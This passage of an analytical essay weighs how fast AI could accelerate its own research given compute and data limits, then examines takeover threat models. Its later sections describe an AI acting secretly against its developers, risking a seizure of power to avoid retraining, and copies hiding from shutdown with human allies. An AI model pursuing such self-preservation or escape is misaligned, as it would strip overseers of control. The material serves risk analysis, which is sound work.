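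They may be. In 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio for several kinds of software. It was a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition. Davidson's best guess for AI research, which draws heavily on the same work, is 1.2, but he considers anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, a range that includes every row of the table.

Even if m is above 1, the acceleration must eventually end, because all software needs some computing power to do useful work. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden allow for such a limit. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI systems able to do all AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same period.

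The historical estimates share a weakness. Researchers' computers were getting faster while they were improving chess programs and image recognition, so some of the progress attributed to thinking in these estimates may have come from having more computing power to test ideas with.

### The compute objection

The limited-impact argument also applies to AI research itself. To test a new training method, a laboratory has to train a model with it, which takes chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers may spend their time waiting for results.

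*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing needed to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the finished models as three separate bottlenecks. In a software intelligence explosion, all three would have to share a fixed stock of chips. People could also be a bottleneck if AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity for that case, with the same formula that Erdil and Besiroglu give for an economy in which everyone moves into the tasks AI can't do. If people still had to do a tenth of the research and the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 0.5, unlimited AI could raise research capacity at most a hundredfold.

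A limit on self-improvement can be so high that it makes little difference. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and chips is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would then take 12 days. Few people who argue that AGI would change little have such a high limit in mind.

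The answer is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights on researchers and chips, the same formula gives a ceiling of 2 if σ is 0.5. One argument against a σ this low is that computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. But chips also became far cheaper relative to researchers, which gave laboratories a good reason to buy more.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this change in prices to estimate σ. They gathered figures on staff, pay, computing and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. If a laboratory keeps its costs down, then

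change in ln(computing / researchers) = σ × change in ln(wage / price of computing)

Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers, is 2.58. A value above 1 means that laboratories shifted their spending towards chips as chips got cheaper, which suggests that chips and researchers can easily replace each other.

They then repeated the estimate, counting experiments instead of raw computing. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, and those models kept growing. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

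The same history can give both answers. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a laboratory responds by buying 380 times as much computing per researcher. That implies a σ of 2.58. But suppose the largest training runs also grow 380-fold. The laboratory can then run only as many full-size experiments per researcher as before, although each one costs 38 times as much relative to a researcher's pay. Measured this way, σ is zero, because the ratio of experiments to researchers hasn't changed despite the higher price.

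The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites an Epoch AI analysis titled *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*.

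Whitfill and Wu think an explosion is possible if σ and m are both above 1. If σ is below 1, their model allows one only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could start an explosion unaided. They find this fairly implausible.

One reply is that experiments and training runs will get faster too, as Eth and Davidson expect. If doubling the quality of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, neither runs short, σ no longer matters, and an explosion again requires only that m be above 1. This reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. But if they use each efficiency gain to build a more capable model, and can learn only from experiments at that model's scale, the number of experiments stays fixed and the objection still holds.

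*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. It calls the evidence on computing mixed, and says that an explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who did the calculations above with Wu, argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. A laboratory could learn a lot by giving similar teams different amounts of computing and comparing what they discovered.

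### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published the first detailed look at how much AI was speeding up AI research inside a leading company. For this report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from August to October.

METR estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

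The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks. On that score, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous.

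METR saw much more than this. Its list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing used for each, scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts and estimates of the speed-up. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees but did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks. The bottleneck details matter most to the limited-impact argument. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that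 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see why METR reached that conclusion.

### Tenfold researchers, twofold progress

People on both sides can use METR's result. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. If that is even roughly right, a 12-fold speedup for researchers only doubled the pace of progress, much as Amdahl's formula implies.

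Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only the software part sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of two, and she takes two to three as reasonable. Better software in turn comes from researchers and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't change, then

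speed-up in software = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

so researchers must have become four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

On Cotra's assumptions, the supply of chips already limits AI research a great deal. Researchers who worked ten times as fast would otherwise make software progress ten times as fast, but under the square root they make it only about three times as fast. The square root has no upper limit, though, so researchers a hundred times as fast would still make software progress ten times as fast.

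Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that the number of experiments stayed the same. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has every reason to give them more chips to test them on. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing that trains the models, which is separate from the computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

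software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If labour and computing both quadruple, software progress also quadruples, but AI labour alone would have made it only 2.1 times as fast. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, part of the speed-up came from buying hardware, and Anthropic could not have repeated the speed-up with software alone.

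One fast year also doesn't show that m is above 1. A company that gets much better tools will speed up once and then gradually slow down, even if m is 0.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures. That acceleration coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, so it may have come from a new method rather than from AI improving itself. We could conclude that m is above 1 only if the pace kept rising for several years without a matching rise in computing.

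Still, the result surprised even people who had expected rapid change. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, calculates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

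### Which limits a much better AI would escape

Suppose a software intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence within a year or two. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests judging what follows by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world would make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think physical technology would hardly change during the explosion, but that the superintelligence would then need only days to months to create things that would have taken people centuries. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI would also have to automate the factories that supply it, which would take years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

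The fast view requires the superintelligence to get past every limit in this debate, and some are much easier to escape than others.

Self-improvement loosens the limit set by missing data but can't remove it. A better learner could get more from existing records, including connections between fields that no single scientist knows well. But where those records don't settle a question, even a superintelligence has to collect new data.

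A superintelligence could choose better places to look, but this saves fewer tests when candidates can be tested in groups. Finding the one ingredient in 1,000 that spoils a product takes ten group tests. A superintelligence that could rule out 968 of the ingredients from what it already knew would still need five tests to search the remaining 32, so eliminating 97% of the candidates would only halve the number of tests. Where candidates must be tested one at a time, as with different drugs in patients, the same knowledge would cut the average from about 500 tests to about 16.

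If Reed is right that AI research cut off from the world mostly improves test scores, the systems would have to practise on real problems before even this loosening could happen. The need for practice would also slow the intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the need for data could hold back progress in some fields far more than in others.

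Simulation takes a lot of computing power, and self-improvement would loosen this limit more than any other, because designing a better surrogate model is itself AI research. For systems such as robot legs and single proteins, a superintelligence could probably run simulations with far less computing power than today's require.

Doing the exact calculation faster would help much less. The work required by CCSD(T), a standard method for very accurate chemistry, grows roughly as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a program a million times as efficient could handle molecules only about seven times as large. A superintelligence would therefore have to find good shortcuts, as AlphaFold did, and check them. Too few measurements exist to build such a shortcut for a human cell, so a lack of data would limit the simulation. Simulating cells would also use chips that could otherwise run AI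 researchers, at least while the stock of chips is fixed.

Self-improvement would not speed up biological processes, but a superintelligence could reduce the number of experiments that must be done in sequence. If an advance takes people ten rounds of experiments lasting three years each, a machine that needed only two rounds would take six years instead of thirty. Even a machine that got everything right the first time would need three years to confirm the result.

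Centuries of progress in a few days would therefore require experiments that take minutes. Some experiments are that fast, since many chemical reactions finish in seconds and testing whether a molecular machine works might take less than a second. So the fast view is less far-fetched for very small devices than for medicine, and weakest for a treatment meant to keep people healthy for fifty years.

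AI research has delays too, because training and testing each new model takes time. There is no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow an explosion, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it. In the table's first row, where m is 2, the fifth doubling of software takes three months. If no later doubling could be faster, ten doublings would take about four years instead of 3.3.

Self-improvement would change factories least in the first months, because a software intelligence explosion would produce a superintelligence in a world with the same mines, power stations and machine tools as the year before.

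Chips are a partial exception, because better software lets each one do more. If the software's efficiency doubled ten times, existing chips could do about 1,000 times as much AI work. Expanding computing capacity that much would take nearly six years at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. But better software would not increase a steelworks' output 1,000-fold.

A superintelligence could still get more out of existing factories than people do, but the tenfold rise in output that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI-directed workers would take a few years. After that, the superintelligence would have to shorten the time robots and factories take to build copies of themselves. If that time started at a year, even a machine that already knew how to build everything on Cotra's list would end its first year with about twice as many robots as it began with.

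## Whether limited usefulness would mean limited danger

If a superintelligence needed a year to double its number of robots, it would also need a long time to build a robot army. Kelly and Hosu both take comfort from limits like this. Kelly told readers of *Thinkism* that they could relax, and Kelly (2017) writes that the question he hears most at his talks is whether AI will take all our jobs and resources and drive us extinct. Hosu, in *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, dismisses the promise and the threat of AGI as a single myth. Porcino, in *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism*, states the inference that because we can't solve problems just by thinking about them, a super smart AI can't think its way to taking over the world.

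Limited usefulness would mean limited danger only if the same limits restricted harm as much as benefit. The inference is also stronger if AGI would be useless than if it would be useful but slow to spread. A useless AGI would be fairly safe, partly because nobody would pay to run many copies of it or connect it to anything important. If AGI were useful but slow to spread, people would still connect it to more things every year.

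### The case for relaxing

Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) made the most detailed case that a takeover would be slow. It answered an essay in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI that orders custom proteins by email, uses them to start making microscopic machines, and then kills everyone at once. Sokolsky objected that no AI could get all of this right without trial and error, and that people would have to carry out its experiments.

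He estimates, based on how long earlier inventions took, that AGI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers. By his count, aircraft took 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production, mRNA vaccines took 36 years, and the atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's paper on relativity. He excludes quick projects, such as a jet fighter that Lockheed built in 143 days, because their engineers were improving on something that already existed.

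These figures depend heavily on the start and end dates Sokolsky chose. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima, and for most of the time before that discovery nobody was trying to build a bomb. One of his readers pointed out that 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, which began only about 15 years into the 27 he counts. So a determined effort might take much less than 30 years, though the bomb also needed the open support of a rich government, which an AI working in secret would not have.

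Sokolsky's better argument is that an AI would depend on people for its supplies. Even making a pencil takes loggers, miners, sailors and power stations, and he estimates that this involves tens of millions of people. An AI that killed the people it depended on would soon lose its electricity and spare parts, so an AI with any plans for the future would have to replace those people with robots first.

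A plan for seizing power would also be hard to rehearse. Suppose it has ten steps that nobody has tried, each with an 80% chance of working the first time. The whole plan then has an 11% chance of working. A laboratory would repeat the steps that failed, but an AI acting in secret might not get another chance. In the discussion of *We will be around in 30 years*, a commenter adds that such an AI couldn't fully trust what it had learned about the world, since people might have faked some of it. It would also, the commenter says, have to run many experiments without anyone noticing. *The bullseye framework* predicts that AGI will be especially flawed at things nobody built it to do, such as conquering the planet. Its example is Bobby Fischer, who played superb chess but believed insane conspiracy theories.

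### What Sokolsky's readers said

Several readers accepted that AGI would need trial and error but not that it would need decades. One thought the speed would depend on whether the AI had to hide. Secrecy might slow its research a lot, but if people cooperated, it could work much faster than human researchers do now. Companies would have good reason to cooperate with an AGI that was useful to them.

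Some skills are also easy to practise. Another reader suggested that an AI could learn to influence people by trying to make a cat-video channel popular, where failure would have almost no consequences for it. A third described the ideal experiment as one that takes five seconds on a hacked smart toilet. *The bullseye framework* acknowledges that developers may train AGI in many of the skills needed for conquest, including strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants. Its argument about flaws is therefore stronger for a new AI than for one that companies have used and corrected for ten years.

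The argument about supplies assumes that the AI loses little by waiting. Suppose it gives itself a 5% chance of keeping its data centres running without people. If nobody threatens it, waiting is obviously better. But if its developers are about to retrain it to want something else, waiting would do almost nothing for its present goals, and it might take the 5% chance. One reader made roughly this objection, and another replied that an AI in that position might prefer a compromise that achieved part of its goals. But the second reader added that nobody should rely on the AI's dependence on people instead of giving it good aims.

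The reader who made the boldest claim doubted that people would survive more than a year after the release of an AGI that could plan as well as most accountants, and promised a long explanation. Someone later noticed that the reader's account had apparently been closed and asked whether the explanation was still coming.

Sokolsky doesn't conclude that AGI is safe either. In his forecast, it appears around 2040, and after a few peaceful years people mock the researchers who warned about it. The AI then spends at least three decades persuading people to hand over their supply chains, and kills them once it no longer needs their help. He hopes people would use the time to manage the AI's dealings with the physical world more carefully. They might, but his forecast suggests they would find it hard to stay worried.

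### Harm can take fewer steps

A new medicine has to get through all eight stages in the drug table, and only about 4% of projects do. But a single failure can be enough to cause harm. In 1937 an American company sold a useful antibacterial drug dissolved in a sweet liquid without checking whether the liquid was poisonous. It was, and more than 100 people died. People who don't care about safety can also skip most of the trials and reviews that take up eight of the 13.5 years in the table.

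Deliberately causing harm on a huge scale is much harder than causing an accident, though. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, and it spent years trying to kill large numbers of people. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen. The cult ran into some of the limits that Hosu and Kelly describe, such as the difficulty of making things reliably.

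Sokolsky considered an AI that wouldn't mind dying with its victims and so wouldn't need to replace their labour. He argued that it would have to use either an attack people could already carry out, in which case AI would add only somewhat to the danger, or one that needed new technology, which would take decades to develop. A reader replied that few people could carry out the first kind of attack, and that those few usually don't want to.

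AI could greatly increase the number of likely attackers even if it made no new kind of attack possible. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to carry out a terrible attack, and one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of superintelligence is that it would give people enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not it ever escaped anyone's control. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Even someone who doubts that AI will be very capable can worry about misuse. Marcus suspects that Anthropic's Mythos model probably isn't AGI, but he says in *What should we take from Anthropic’s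 (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm.

Aum's failure is still a reason for some doubt. Expert advice would have helped the cult, but the cult would also have needed materials, equipment and luck, which AI advice doesn't directly supply.

### Many ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. He relies on numbers instead. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level system could use the same computing power to run a vast number of copies. If training took 10³⁰ operations, for example, and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, the company could run

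10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 320 million copies for a year

Karnofsky estimated that several hundred million copies of a system built around 2036 could run, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. Li and Bye estimate that chips made by 2027 could run nearly as many agents.

He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. They could earn money, hire human helpers, and take over robots and weapons that people had already put under AI control. He discussed the subject again in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

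Karnofsky openly assumes that the copies want to do this and would work together, and leaves the reasons for another essay. Today's agents often cooperate badly, which for now is evidence against the assumption that the copies would work together. But copies of one system may share flaws, and this matters more for danger than it did for research. Suppose each of 100 million copies has a 1% chance of turning against its users. If the chances are independent, about a million copies turn and the other 99 million could help stop them. If all the copies share one flaw, there is a 99% chance that none turns and a 1% chance that they all do.

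People could also switch the copies off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the copies, because most would run in a few large data centres and would first need somewhere safe from shutdown. He thinks they could find it, for instance by having human allies rent property for them. This is the weakest part of his argument, since a secret base on that scale would need a lot of electricity and new hardware for years. But shutting down AI that did much of the world's work would be very expensive, so people might hesitate, though they would have much less reason to if AGI were as useless as Hosu's title claims.

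### Software flaws

One reader replied to Sokolsky with one word, "Hacking". Another answered that the important American weapons systems are not connected to the ordinary internet, but the first reader had a point, because the limits on data, simulation, materials and time hardly apply to software. An attacker with a copy of a program can test ideas on it in seconds, make free copies of whatever works, and use it from another continent. In June 2017, hackers without AGI released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, which spread to companies around the world within hours and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

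An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it, which means using it to do something the program shouldn't allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on how well Claude Mythos Preview does each. In April 2026, Anthropic gave this model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

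The model was clearly better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, into one score and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The model also took over all of one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they looked harder. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already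 very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly saved people time by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious.

Tests also tend to be easier than real attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones, but Quinn reports that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

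Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI and makes this kind of harm worse. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a fix after the software's maker announces a flaw. If attackers need 25 days to work out an exploit, the hospital is exposed for five days. If AI lets them do it in one day, the hospital is exposed for 29. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but they still have to install the fixes.

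### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, is an even clearer test of Kelly's view that thinking alone achieves little. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of the most widely used cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use.

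By December this was no longer true of every finding. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told American agencies about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography now used online.

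These weaknesses were already in the mathematics, so nobody needed a new laboratory or a rare metal to find them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine that only thinks can't gain power worth worrying about. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, and others could too.

The statement also says that the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public or affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. An American official gave Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) the reassurance quoted in their title, *The world is not ending*. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much work it would take to turn the discoveries into practical attacks.

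People can read about the old cryptography's weaknesses much faster than it can be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, while American and British authorities had set a goal of early 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Even a prompt switch can't protect the encrypted messages that America's adversaries are already storing in the hope of reading them later.

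### From computers to physical harm

None of this shows that AI could cause a physical catastrophe. Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography helps protect cars and electrical grids. But an attacker who broke it would still have to reach the machinery, understand it, and do damage that engineers couldn't quickly repair. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand, and restored it within hours.

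AI could launch such attacks more often and in many places at once, and the staff can't be everywhere. A blackout lasting weeks could kill a great many people. But to kill nearly everyone, an attacker would need something that kept working while the survivors fought back, and the limits on materials, tests and time that slow down a new drug or a robot factory would probably slow down building it too.
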